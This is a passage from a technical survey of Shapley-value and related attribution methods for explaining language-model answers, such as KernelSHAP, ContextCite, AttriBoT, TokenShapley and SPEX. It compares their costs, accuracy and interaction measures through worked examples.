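| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The entries for symmetry and null players in the first row are weaker guarantees than they appear. They mean that a part scores zero if its measured effect is zero in every comparison. When the model generates new answers each time, even a part that has no effect will rarely meet that condition, because two answers to the same prompt can differ.

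The sliding window saves model calls by computing Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time while all the others stay in the prompt. The window then moves by one part, and each part's score is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. A window of one part gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the prompt gives the Shapley value.

The height example shows what goes wrong in between. With the texts in the order A, B, C and a window of two, the first window holds A and B. Text C stays in the prompt and is enough for the answer, so A and B both get 0. In the second window, B and C get 1/2 each. The final scores are 0 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C, which add up to 3/4 instead of 1. A and B also get different scores although they play the same role. If C is between A and B, all three texts get 1/2, even though the order doesn't change the answer in this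 example.

Naudot and colleagues use a game with four parts to prove that efficiency and symmetry fail. Their algorithm keeps the parts outside the window, but their calculation leaves them out, so they give scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 instead of 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. Both properties fail with either set of scores.

They then compared the methods on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini by giving it lists of a patient's symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. They treated each symptom as a part, and the value was the similarity between embeddings of the new answer and the original one. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to a low 0.2. The standard for comparison was the Shapley value computed with new answers. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement with this standard varied least for the Shapley version with stored answers, more for a window of three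 symptoms, and most for leave-one-out. From four to ten symptoms, the time for both Shapley versions grew exponentially, while the time for the other two methods grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. The experiment shows how well the shortcuts reproduce one noisy set of Shapley values, but it was not designed to show whether any of them identified the symptoms that determined the diagnosis.

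Averaging several answers for each subset reduces the noise. If the investigator stores these averages and uses them in every comparison, the scores add up again, and the spread of the individual answers shows how uncertain the scores are. Chen and Guo repeated their whole analysis 30 times and averaged the scores. Additivity justifies this, because the average of the Shapley values is the Shapley value of the average game. For Silicon Valley Bank, credit risks came first in every run. Three headings with average scores between 0.96 and 1.02 changed order between runs, and their ranks were off by about one position on average. Repetition shows which differences are too small to report, but it cannot correct a badly chosen value.

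Log-probabilities are steadier, but Shilpika and colleagues found that they can still vary slightly between runs on graphics processors, even when the text is identical. This happens because the hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The researchers forced the software to repeat its calculations exactly, which made it slower.

### Why this answer rather than another

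People who ask why a model gave an answer often have an alternative in mind. A rejected applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank's system answered "no" rather than "yes", and cares little about why it answered in English. To account for the alternative, the value function can be the probability of the actual answer minus that of the alternative, or the same difference in log-probabilities.

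Chen and Guo give the numbers for a small example. A language model assigns companies to industries, and its input is "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." The parts are "AI" and "lending", and removing a part means deleting it.

| Words present | Technology | Finance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 | −0.77 |
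| both | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The model chose technology. If the value is the probability of technology alone, "AI" gets 0.545 and "lending" gets −0.225, so "lending" appears less than half as important. If the value is the probability of technology minus the probability of finance, "AI" gets 0.855 and "lending" gets −0.705. The two words then have almost equal weight, because "lending" raises the probability of finance more than it lowers the probability of technology.

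The choice of alternative can also separate causes that a single score would mix. In Nguyen's translation example, the English word "black" should get most of the credit when "noir" is compared with "blanc" (white). When "noir" is compared with a word that could not follow "Le chien est", such as another "est", those French words should get much more of the credit than in the first comparison.

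## What the computation costs and how it is cut

Once an investigator has chosen the parts, the form of removal and the value function, each subset takes one model call to evaluate. Exact Shapley values require evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of n parts, so twenty documents need 1,048,576 calls, and each further document doubles the number. Leave-one-out scores need n + 1 calls, or 21 for the same documents. Most practical methods fall between these two, either estimating the Shapley value from a sample of subsets or computing a different score that needs fewer calls.

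### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate averages each part's marginal contributions over m random orders. For each order, the investigator adds the parts one at a time, putting each in its original place in the prompt. The empty and full prompts are the same in every order, so the total is m(n − 1) + 2 calls. The estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of orders.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a number of orders that is always enough. If marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, the probability that one part's estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The probability that at least one of n estimates is off by that much is at most n times as large. Setting this to δ, the risk the investigator accepts, and solving for m gives

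m = (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For 100 parts, an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, the number of orders needed is 800 × ln(4,000), or about 6,600, which takes about 660,000 calls. The number of orders grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, but it quadruples when the error is halved. An investigator who can't read the answer's probability and instead estimates it from a hundred runs per prompt would need about 66 million calls.

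This bound is a worst case, because it has to cover a part that adds 1 in half of the orders and subtracts 1 in the other half. Most retrieved documents probably add close to nothing in any order, so their averages settle after far fewer orders. If no part ever lowers the probability of the answer, the contributions lie between 0 and 1, and a quarter as many orders are enough. With log-probabilities, the bound can require far more orders, because log-probabilities have no lower limit and a single document can change them by much more than 1.

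Computing budgets are far smaller in practice. Wang and colleagues used five orders for long documents split into 100-word passages and ten orders for sets of 50 retrieved texts, which comes to between 500 and 900 calls per answer. They chose these numbers to match the computation used by their own method, TracLLM, which searches through smaller and smaller groups of texts.

A small sample of orders can miss a text's effect entirely. In the height example, text A adds something in only one of the six orders, so five random orders give it a score of zero 40% of the time, and ten orders do so 16% of the time. Adding irrelevant texts to the prompt doesn't change these odds, because only the relative order of A, B and C matters. An auditor who has sampled ten orders should not report a score of zero as evidence that a text had no effect.

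### Shapley values from a regression

When an investigator samples orders, each call helps to score only two parts: the one just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, uses each call to score all the parts. It fits an additive surrogate that starts from the value of the empty prompt. The scores x are those that minimise

the sum, over all S, of w(S) × [v(S) − v(empty) − the sum of x over the parts in S]²

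where the weight of a subset with s parts is

w(S) = 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The sum leaves out the empty and full prompts, whose weights would be infinite. Instead, the scores have to add up to the difference between those two prompts. If the regression includes every other subset, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The height example confirms this. With three texts, each of the six remaining subsets has a weight of 1/6. If a, b and c are the scores and add up to 1, the sum of the squared errors is 2a² + 2b² + c² + (1 − c)². This is smallest when a and b are 1/6 and c is 2/3, the same values as the average over orders.

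To save calls, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets, drawn with probability proportional to their weights. This favours very small and very large subsets. With 100 parts, about a fifth of the draws contain only one part or lack only one. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that this is a heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, uses leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can affect a regression. They proved that the leverage score of a subset containing s of the n parts is 1/C(n, s), so sampling by leverage means choosing a size uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size. With 100 parts, only about 2% of the draws then contain one part or lack one.

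Both methods improve further if the program avoids drawing the same subset twice and pairs each subset it draws with its complement, measuring the subset that contains all the other parts as well. Pairing alone cut the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more in Musco and Witter's tests of different sample sizes.

They also proved that a number of calls roughly proportional to n log n is enough for an accurate estimate. The squared error of the scores, summed over the parts, is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. Making more calls reduces ε. The factor γ depends on the prompt and is the ratio of the variation in value that an additive surrogate cannot fit to the variation that it can. It is zero when the parts do not interact and 2 in the height example. Redundancy and synergy therefore make Shapley values harder to estimate as well as harder to interpret.

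The guarantee is less of an advance over sampling orders than it may seem, because sampling orders also needs about n log n calls for a fixed error. When the inputs don't interact, a single order gives the exact values. Neither method guarantees a small error relative to each score, so small scores are the least certain. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large inputs.

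The case for the newer estimators rests mainly on experiments. Musco and Witter tested them on eight tabular datasets, using a model built from decision trees because its exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the KernelSHAP version in the SHAP library and was consistently more accurate than sampling orders. With ten calls per part, on the dataset with the largest errors, the mean squared error relative to the true scores was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. These results may not carry over to language models, where the amount of interaction could be quite different. Musco and Witter also report that Tyler Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP, so the lack of a guarantee is no longer a reason to avoid it.

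*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) applies KernelSHAP to retrieved documents, using ten calls per document, or all 2ⁿ subsets of the n documents if that is fewer. The original answer is kept fixed and each call gives the probability of every token in it, so scoring single words of the answer takes no additional calls. To get more out of the same calls, the method fits 200 regressions to random selections of the results and averages the scores, instead of fitting one regression to all the results.

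On 200 questions with five documents each, the averaged scores were closer to the exact Shapley values than scores from a single regression. But the comparison used 20 calls, and computing exact values for five documents takes only 32. The method would be more useful with ten documents, where the budget is 100 calls and exact values take 1,024, though this test did not measure its accuracy there.

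### ContextCite and sparse surrogates

Even ten calls per part is a lot when the parts are the sentences of a long article. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, can use fewer calls than there are parts, because it assumes that only a few parts matter. It works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the sentences, including each sentence with a probability of one half.
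2. For each subset, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, and use its weights as the scores.

The logit is used because a sum of weights can fall outside the range 0 to 1, which a probability can't. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. For a long answer, whose probability is tiny, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

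In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 calls to the model were enough to fit a surrogate with 98 weights, one for each sentence. An ordinary regression can't determine that many weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a regression that adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights and makes most of them exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given piece of text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and found that the number was often small, even in long contexts.

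Tests of ContextCite used 32, 64, 128 and 256 model calls on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. The models were Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and several methods that don't remove any text, such as adding up the model's attention to each sentence. More calls could improve its results further.

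The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* sets its strength to 0.01. With many calls, this shrinks each weight by about 0.04 logits and removes any weight smaller than that. At a probability of one half, 0.04 logits equals one percentage point. With few calls, chance differences between the subsets are a greater risk than the penalty, because they can hide a real effect or create a false one.

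A larger limitation is that ContextCite's weights are not Shapley values. Without the penalty, a linear fit to all subsets gives the Banzhaf values of whatever quantity it predicts. In the height example, a fit to the values themselves gives weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. It predicts 0.5 for A and B together, although the two are enough for the answer, and 1.25 for all three texts. The surrogate has no terms for pairs of texts, and SPEX and ProxySPEX add them. ContextCite also has the Banzhaf value's problem with copies, so a decisive text that appears ten times gets almost no credit.

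### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out needs few calls, but each processes nearly the whole prompt. If a document doubles in length and the parts stay the same size, both the number of calls and the length of each call double, so the computation quadruples. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines three ways to reduce the computation.

The first saving comes from reusing earlier computation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing the 80th of 100 documents therefore leaves the results for the first 79 unchanged, and the program can load them from memory. On average this saves about half of the computation, which would ideally double the speed. The measured speedup was 1.6 times, and the scores were the same except for small rounding differences. ContextCite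 and KernelSHAP would gain less because they test random subsets of the input, and two random subsets rarely begin with the same long run of text.

Grouping sentences by paragraph further reduces the number of calls on the full prompt. The program first scores each paragraph by removing it from the prompt. It then keeps only the highest-scoring paragraphs and scores their sentences in this shorter prompt. If it keeps two of ten paragraphs, each with ten sentences, this takes 11 calls on the full prompt and 21 on the shorter one, instead of 101 on the full prompt. Grouping relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B on questions from HotpotQA.

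The assumption fails when parts can replace each other. Suppose texts A and B are in one paragraph and C is in another. Removing either paragraph alone leaves the answer intact, so both score zero, and the program may discard them and keep paragraphs with slight random effects instead. If it keeps only one of the two, the texts in that paragraph become necessary because their replacement is gone.

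Using a smaller stand-in model reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family computes how likely that answer is with each part of the input removed. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with one billion parameters needs about a seventieth as much as one with 70 billion. The stand-in's scores had a correlation with the large model's scores of 0.94 when the stand-in had eight billion parameters and 0.88 when it had one billion.

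These scores describe the stand-in, which seriously limits their use in auditing the large model. It is safer to use the stand-in to choose candidates and then score them with the large model. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring sentences from the eight-billion-parameter stand-in, these included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores in the large model, so the second stage would miss the other 15%.

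The combined methods were in some cases more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, and faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT reproduced leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite did, with far less computation. But ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so the comparison favours AttriBoT. The faster methods also share leave-one-out's weakness with redundant text.

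### From documents down to words

Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, apply a similar descent to Shapley values. They sample orders of the documents, split only the high-scoring documents into sentences, and then only the high-scoring sentences into words. Suppose a prompt has 20 documents, each with ten sentences of 20 words. One order over all the words takes about 4,000 calls. If they split two documents into 20 sentences, and three of those sentences into 60 words, one order at each level takes about 20 + 20 + 60 = 100 calls.

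In Enouen and colleagues' value function, the model writes a new answer for each subset, which usually takes one step per token. To save time, the program stores every answer so far. For each new subset, the model checks in a single step whether it would give one of the stored answers, and it writes out an answer only if it wouldn't. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, most subsets might lead to "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and a few to "Marie Curie", so the check would usually succeed. This technique, called speculative decoding, doesn't change the answers. Enouen and colleagues report that their method reduces the time needed to score single tokens from hours to minutes, and the time needed to score documents to seconds.

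The descent can miss words whose importance depends on a document that scored too low to be split. The scores also differ from ordinary Shapley values, because Enouen and colleagues treat the parts as voters who elect an answer. A part gains credit when adding it makes an answer more likely, but loses none when adding it makes the answer less likely. A document that adds 1 in half of the orders and subtracts 1 in the other half would score 1/2 instead of zero. This helps find documents with any effect, but the scores no longer add up to the value of the full prompt.

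MaxShapley and Cluster Shapley reduce the computation when the inputs are retrieved documents, and Liaw and colleagues' sketching method reduces it when the inputs are the tokens of a long prompt.

### Replacing the model with a vote

All the methods described so far run a language model with parts of the input missing. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the model with a much simpler predictor whose Shapley values have an exact formula. It has little in common with TokenSHAP, despite the similar name.

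A model reads the context, and for each token the program stores the token and the hidden state just before it, a list of numbers that represents the preceding text. To explain one token of the answer, the program finds the K stored states closest to the hidden state just before that token. Each of these states counts as a vote for the token that followed it in the context, and closer states have more weight. A subset of the context has value 1 if the votes for the actual answer token at least equal the votes against it, and 0 otherwise.

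Suppose K is 1, the answer token is "Charlie", and the three closest stored states were followed by "Charlie", "Bob" and "Charlie", from nearest to farthest. A subset of these tokens has value 1 if the nearest token in it is "Charlie". Averaging each token's effect on the value over the six orders in which the tokens can be added gives scores of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. For larger cases, the program can count subsets instead of going through every order. A token changes the value only if it is among the K nearest and changes the result of the vote, so the program counts the subsets of each size in which that happens. For N context tokens, the time this takes grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ.

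These Shapley values are exact for the vote, but not for the language model. The difference matters because a context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. Text A, "Alice is taller than Bob", doesn't contain the word "Charlie", so it gets no credit for that word in the answer, even if the model used A and B to reach the answer. If a model answers "yes" from documents that never use the word, no token in them can get a positive score. The method is better suited to tracing a name or number that the model has copied.

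Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley is 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing single tokens. Removal tests are less favourable. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) removed the highest-scoring segment from a context and measured how much of Llama 3 8B's accuracy gain from that context was lost. The loss was 6% for TokenShapley, 38% for both ContextCite and AttriBoT, and 75% for TracLLM. TokenShapley's top segment recovered 46% of the gain on its own, so it evidently contained helpful information that the model could mostly do without when the other segments were present.

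### Calls, access and time

The table compares the methods for a prompt with n parts. "Answer probability" means access to the probability of a fixed answer under a changed prompt.

| Method | Model calls | Calls for 100 parts | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | 2ⁿ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | answer probability | Shapley value |
| Sampling m orders | m(n − 1) + 2 | 992 for ten orders, about 660,000 for the guarantee above | answer probability | Shapley value |
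| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | free choice, for example 10n | 1,000 | answer probability | Shapley value |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 101 | answer probability | leave-one-out score |
| ContextCite | free choice, 32 to 256 in tests | 64 by default | answer probability | surrogate weight |
| AttriBoT, with groups of H parts and a share β kept | n/H + βn + 2 | 32 for groups of ten with two kept | stored internal results, and a smaller related model for the largest savings | leave-one-out score |
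| TextGenSHAP, m orders per level | about m × the number of parts scored at all levels | depends on how many parts it splits | control over how the model generates text | Shapley value of an election between answers |
| TokenShapley | no removals, only a reading of the context and the answer | the same | hidden states | Shapley value of a nearest-neighbour vote |

Timings from Wang and colleagues let us convert these numbers into hours. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on documents that averaged about 11,200 words, or 112 passages. Leave-one-out took 192 seconds, or about 1.7 seconds per call. Five random orders took 456 seconds and ContextCite with 500 calls took 411 seconds, both about 0.8 seconds per call. These calls take less time because, on average, half of the passages are missing.

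At that rate, the 660,000 calls that guarantee an error below 0.05 for 100 passages would take about six days. The calls are independent, so eight identical machines could finish in less than a day. On one machine, ten random orders would take about 13 minutes, leave-one-out about three minutes, and ContextCite, with its default of 64 calls, just under a minute.

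## Measuring how inputs act together

Scores for single parts can't show which parts depend on each other, no matter how many model calls are used to compute them. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, warn that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming they are zero. To check for interactions with few model calls, they suggest removing several parts together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For the three texts about height, the joint effect is 1 and the sum is 0, so five model calls are enough to detect an interaction. The check does not show which texts interact, and it misses interactions that cancel out.

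### One term for every subset

The proof that Shapley values are unique split the game into simple games, one for each group of parts. Economists call the amounts in these games Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, and mathematicians call the calculation that produces them the Möbius transform. A group's dividend is the part of its value that no smaller group inside it accounts for:

m(S) = v(S) − the sum of m(T) over all smaller groups T inside S

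In the height example, the nonzero dividends are 1 for C, 1 for the pair A and B, and −1 for all three texts, as in the proof. The pair A and C has a value of 1 but a dividend of 0, because C already accounts for the whole value. The same is true of B and C. A subset's value is the sum of the dividends of all groups inside it.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members:

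φ(i) = the sum, over all groups S that contain i, of m(S)/|S|

The Shapley value splits the dividend of a group S equally among its members, because the dividend enters the total when the last member joins, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. The Banzhaf value instead gives each member the dividend divided by 2^(|S| − 1), because each part is included independently with probability 1/2, so all the other members are present with probability 1/2^(|S| − 1).

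The effect of a group of words often differs from the sum of the words' separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's rating from positive to negative, and methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Suppose the rating is 2 with neither word, −2 with only one of them and 2 with both. The dividends are then −4 for each word and 8 for the pair, which shows a double negative. The leave-one-out scores are 4 for each word, as if both were words of praise, and the Shapley values are 0 for each.

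### Half of each pair

Many games probably have few important groups larger than two. If a game has only single terms and pair terms, the Shapley value follows a simple rule: a part gets its own term plus half of the term of each pair it belongs to. Writing a(i) for the single terms and b(i, j) for the pair terms, this is

φ(i) = a(i) + ½ × the sum, over all other parts j, of b(i, j)

When inputs are added in a random order, i always adds a(i), and it adds b(i, j) only if j came before it, which happens in half of the orders. The Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value in such a game because j is also present in half of all subsets.

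The rule also shows why the two simplest scores are wrong. The single-part score, a(i), leaves out the pairs, while the leave-one-out score, a(i) plus all of b(i, j), counts every pair in full for both of its members. If there are no larger groups, the Shapley value is the average of these two scores, so an investigator who knows this condition holds needs only 2n + 2 model calls, or 202 for 100 parts. In the height example, which does have a larger group, this shortcut gives 0, 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because it adds half of the three-text term to each score instead of a third.

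Kumar and colleagues object that when a model multiplies its inputs, 10 and 0.1 each get a Shapley value of 0.5. MacLeod and colleagues work out the same kind of case by replacing inputs with random draws instead of deleting them. For independent inputs, the interaction is the product of their distances from their averages. Both averages are zero here, so the interaction is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the terms for each input alone are zero. Each Shapley value of 0.5 is therefore half of the interaction, and reporting the interaction directly would remove most of the confusion.

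### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Dividends describe what a group adds to an empty prompt. A and C have a dividend of 0, although they can replace each other once B is present. To capture this, an interaction index measures a pair's joint effect in the presence of other parts as well. For a pair i and j and a set T of other parts, the joint effect is

v(T, i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

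With T empty, the difference is 1 for A and B. With C in T, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, because C already suffices. The Shapley interaction index averages these differences, giving every size of T the same total weight, so A and B get 1/2. For A and C, the difference is 0 without B and −1 with B, so they get −1/2. B and C also get −1/2. The signs now match what happens in the prompt, where A and B work together and C can replace either half of the inference.

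These scores do not add up to the value of the full prompt, which is 1. The Shapley values of the single texts already sum to 1, and the p

airs add another −1/2. Two later indices make the scores add up by fixing a maximum group size in advance. The Shapley-Taylor index (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2020) keeps the dividends of all groups below that size and splits the dividend of each larger group equally among the groups of the maximum size inside it. With pairs as the maximum, the dividend of −1 for all three texts is split into −1/3 for each pair.

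Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar introduced in 2023, uses regression to fit a surrogate to the model's values. The surrogate has a term for each single part and each group up to the chosen size, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. The regression uses the same kind of weights as KernelSHAP and requires the surrogate to match the model's values exactly on the empty and full prompts.

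| | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends (without the −1 for all three) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 7/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

For both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, adding half of each pair's score to the single score of each input in the pair gives the Shapley values. But their single scores mean different things. A's single score in Shapley-Taylor is exactly what A adds to an empty prompt, while C's single score in Faith-Shap exceeds the value of the whole answer, and the pair scores correct for this. An auditor can easily tell from the sign of the Shapley interaction index whether two documents reinforce or replace each other. Faith-Shap is better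 for predicting what the model does when several documents are missing.

All these indices take much more computation as prompts grow. A prompt with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and more than 75 million groups of five, so methods that list every group soon become too slow. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier software for interaction indices was practical only up to about 20 parts.

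### Idioms and syntax

Measuring the joint effect of a single pair of inputs, though, takes only four model calls. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues used this method in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024) to find which words interact in English Wikipedia text. They tested two small models, GPT-2 (which predicts the next token) and BERT (which fills in masked tokens). They replaced one token, the other, or both with a padding token, and measured how much the change in predicted probabilities from replacing both differed from the sum of the changes from replacing each alone.

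Tokens interacted most when they were close to each other and to the word being predicted, and the interaction fell steadily with distance. To study the effect of grammar, Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs at equal distances. In BERT, words with a close grammatical connection, such as an adjective and its noun, interacted more than words with a remote one, especially when the words were far apart. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2.

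Pairs of words within idioms such as "break a leg" also interacted more than average, as expected for phrases whose meaning does not follow from their words. In BERT this held at all distances, most clearly when the predicted word was nearby, while in GPT-2 it held only at longer distances. Attribution methods should probably treat an idiom as one part, since a score for "leg" alone means little.

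Singhvi and colleagues call their measure a Shapley-Taylor index, but it takes a single joint effect near the full text instead of averaging over many subsets. In the height example, it gives 0 for A and B because C is present in all four prompts, so it misses the synergy. The Hessian has the same limitation because it describes interaction only for small changes around one prompt. Singhvi and colleagues also report only the size of each interaction, so their results don't distinguish words that need each other from words that repeat each other.

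### The Fourier form

To find interactions in a long prompt without listing every group, recent methods write the game in a different way. The Fourier form also has one term per group, but each term is present in every prompt and only its sign changes:

v(S) = the sum, over all groups K, of F(K) × (−1)^(number of members of K in S)

The term for a group K is added when a subset S contains an even number of K's members and subtracted when it contains an odd number. Its coefficient F(K) is the average of v(S) times this sign over all 2ⁿ subsets. In the height example, the coefficients are 5/8 for the empty group, −1/8 each for A alone and B alone, −3/8 for C alone, 1/8 for the pair A and B, −1/8 for each of the other two pairs, and 1/8 for all three texts.

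These numbers are harder to interpret than dividends, but they convert easily into other scores. Multiplying the single terms by −2 gives the Banzhaf values, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. The Shapley value of a part is −2 times the sum of F(K)/|K| over all groups K of odd size that contain that part. For text A, this is −2 × (−1/8 + 1/24) = 1/6.

Terms for groups of even size do not affect the Shapley value, which helps to explain why KernelSHAP improves so much when the program measures each subset together with its complement. If a subset contains an even number of an even group's members, so does its complement, and the same holds for odd numbers. The group's term is therefore the same in both prompts and cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired subsets is equivalent to a regression that includes a term for every pair of parts.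 *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only groups of odd size, which improved the accuracy of Shapley values at larger budgets.

The main advantage of the Fourier form is that it tolerates noise. The dividend of a group of five is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 measurements. If each has an independent error, the dividend's error is about 5.7 times as large as a single measurement's. Kang and colleagues report that one of their earlier algorithms, which searched for large dividends directly, failed in practice for this reason. A Fourier term is an average, so its error shrinks as the number of measurements grows.

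The Fourier form can also have fewer or more terms than the list of dividends. The double negative above has a single Fourier term, with a coefficient of 2 for the pair. If five documents produce an answer only when all are present, there is one dividend but 32 Fourier terms of equal size.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), the method that Kang and colleagues introduced, assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large and that these involve few parts. It treats the search as a problem from digital communication, where a receiver has to recover a message from a noisy signal:

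1. **Coded masks.** Give every part a random label of eight binary digits. Each of the 256 possible strings of eight digits defines one version of the prompt, which keeps a part if its label and the string share an odd number of 1s. Run the model on all 256 versions.
2. **Collisions.** Compute the Fourier transform of the 256 results. It has only 256 terms, so each is the sum of the true terms of many groups. Two groups fall into the same sum if the labels of their members combine to the same string, where 1 and 1 combine to 0.
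3. **Decoding.** Repeat the measurements with a chosen set of parts switched, so that present parts become absent and absent ones present. Switching reverses the sign of a term if it affects an odd number of the group's members. When one large term dominates a sum, the pattern of reversals over many rounds identifies the group.
4. **Untangling.** Do all of this with three independent sets of labels, because groups that collide under one set will probably be separate under another. Subtract every identified term from the sums it belongs to, which may leave another large term on its own, and repeat until no more appear.
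5. **Surrogate.** Add up the identified terms to predict the model's output for any subset, and convert them into dividends or any of the indices above.

The height example can be worked by hand with two-digit labels, 01 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. These labels give four versions of the prompt: the empty one, with value 0, and the three pairs, each with value 1. The labels of A and B combine to 11, which is also C's label, so the term for C and the term for the pair A and B collide, and the transform gives only their sum, −3/8 + 1/8 = −1/4.

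Switching A in all four prompts gives prompts containing only A, only C, only B, and all three texts, with values 0, 1, 0 and 1. The term for the pair changes sign and the term for C does not, so the sum becomes −3/8 − 1/8 = −1/2. The two sums together determine both terms.

SPEX uses a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, to choose which parts of the prompt to switch in each round. For a long prompt with n parts, this takes about 5 × log₂(n) rounds, compared with n rounds for switching the parts one at a time. The basic decoder finds the right group as long as the group's size plus the number of misread signs is at most five, so it can find a group of three despite two misread signs. SPEX also uses a more tolerant decoder that accounts for how clear each sign is.

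The total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) calls. For 100 parts, this gives about 25,500, and the exact number in Kang and colleagues' experiments was 31,488. Ten times as many parts require only about a third more calls. All the calls can run in parallel because the masks don't depend on earlier results. On one machine, 31,488 calls would take about seven hours at 0.8 seconds each, a rate inferred from Wang and colleagues' timings for long documents. Four-digit labels reduce the number of calls to 1,968 but cause more collisions.

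### What the surrogate predicts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated 160 film reviews. In the second, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In the third, the same model answered 100 questions from DROP, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The parts were words in the first and third tasks and sentences in the second.

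The measure was faithfulness, defined as the surrogate's R² on 10,000 random subsets per example. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the surrogate is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative number means it is worse. The column for single-part scores shows the better result from two regressions. One fits Banzhaf values, and the other is LIME, an older method that fits a sparse linear surrogate.

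| Task | Parts | SPEX | Best single-part regression | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

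Kang and colleagues summarise SPEX's improvement on long inputs as up to 20%. For inputs of at least 64 parts, the gain in R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. On shorter inputs, listing all the groups often worked just as well. For HotpotQA prompts with 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on every group of up to three sentences reached an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. SPEX is therefore most useful for prompts too long for such a regression.

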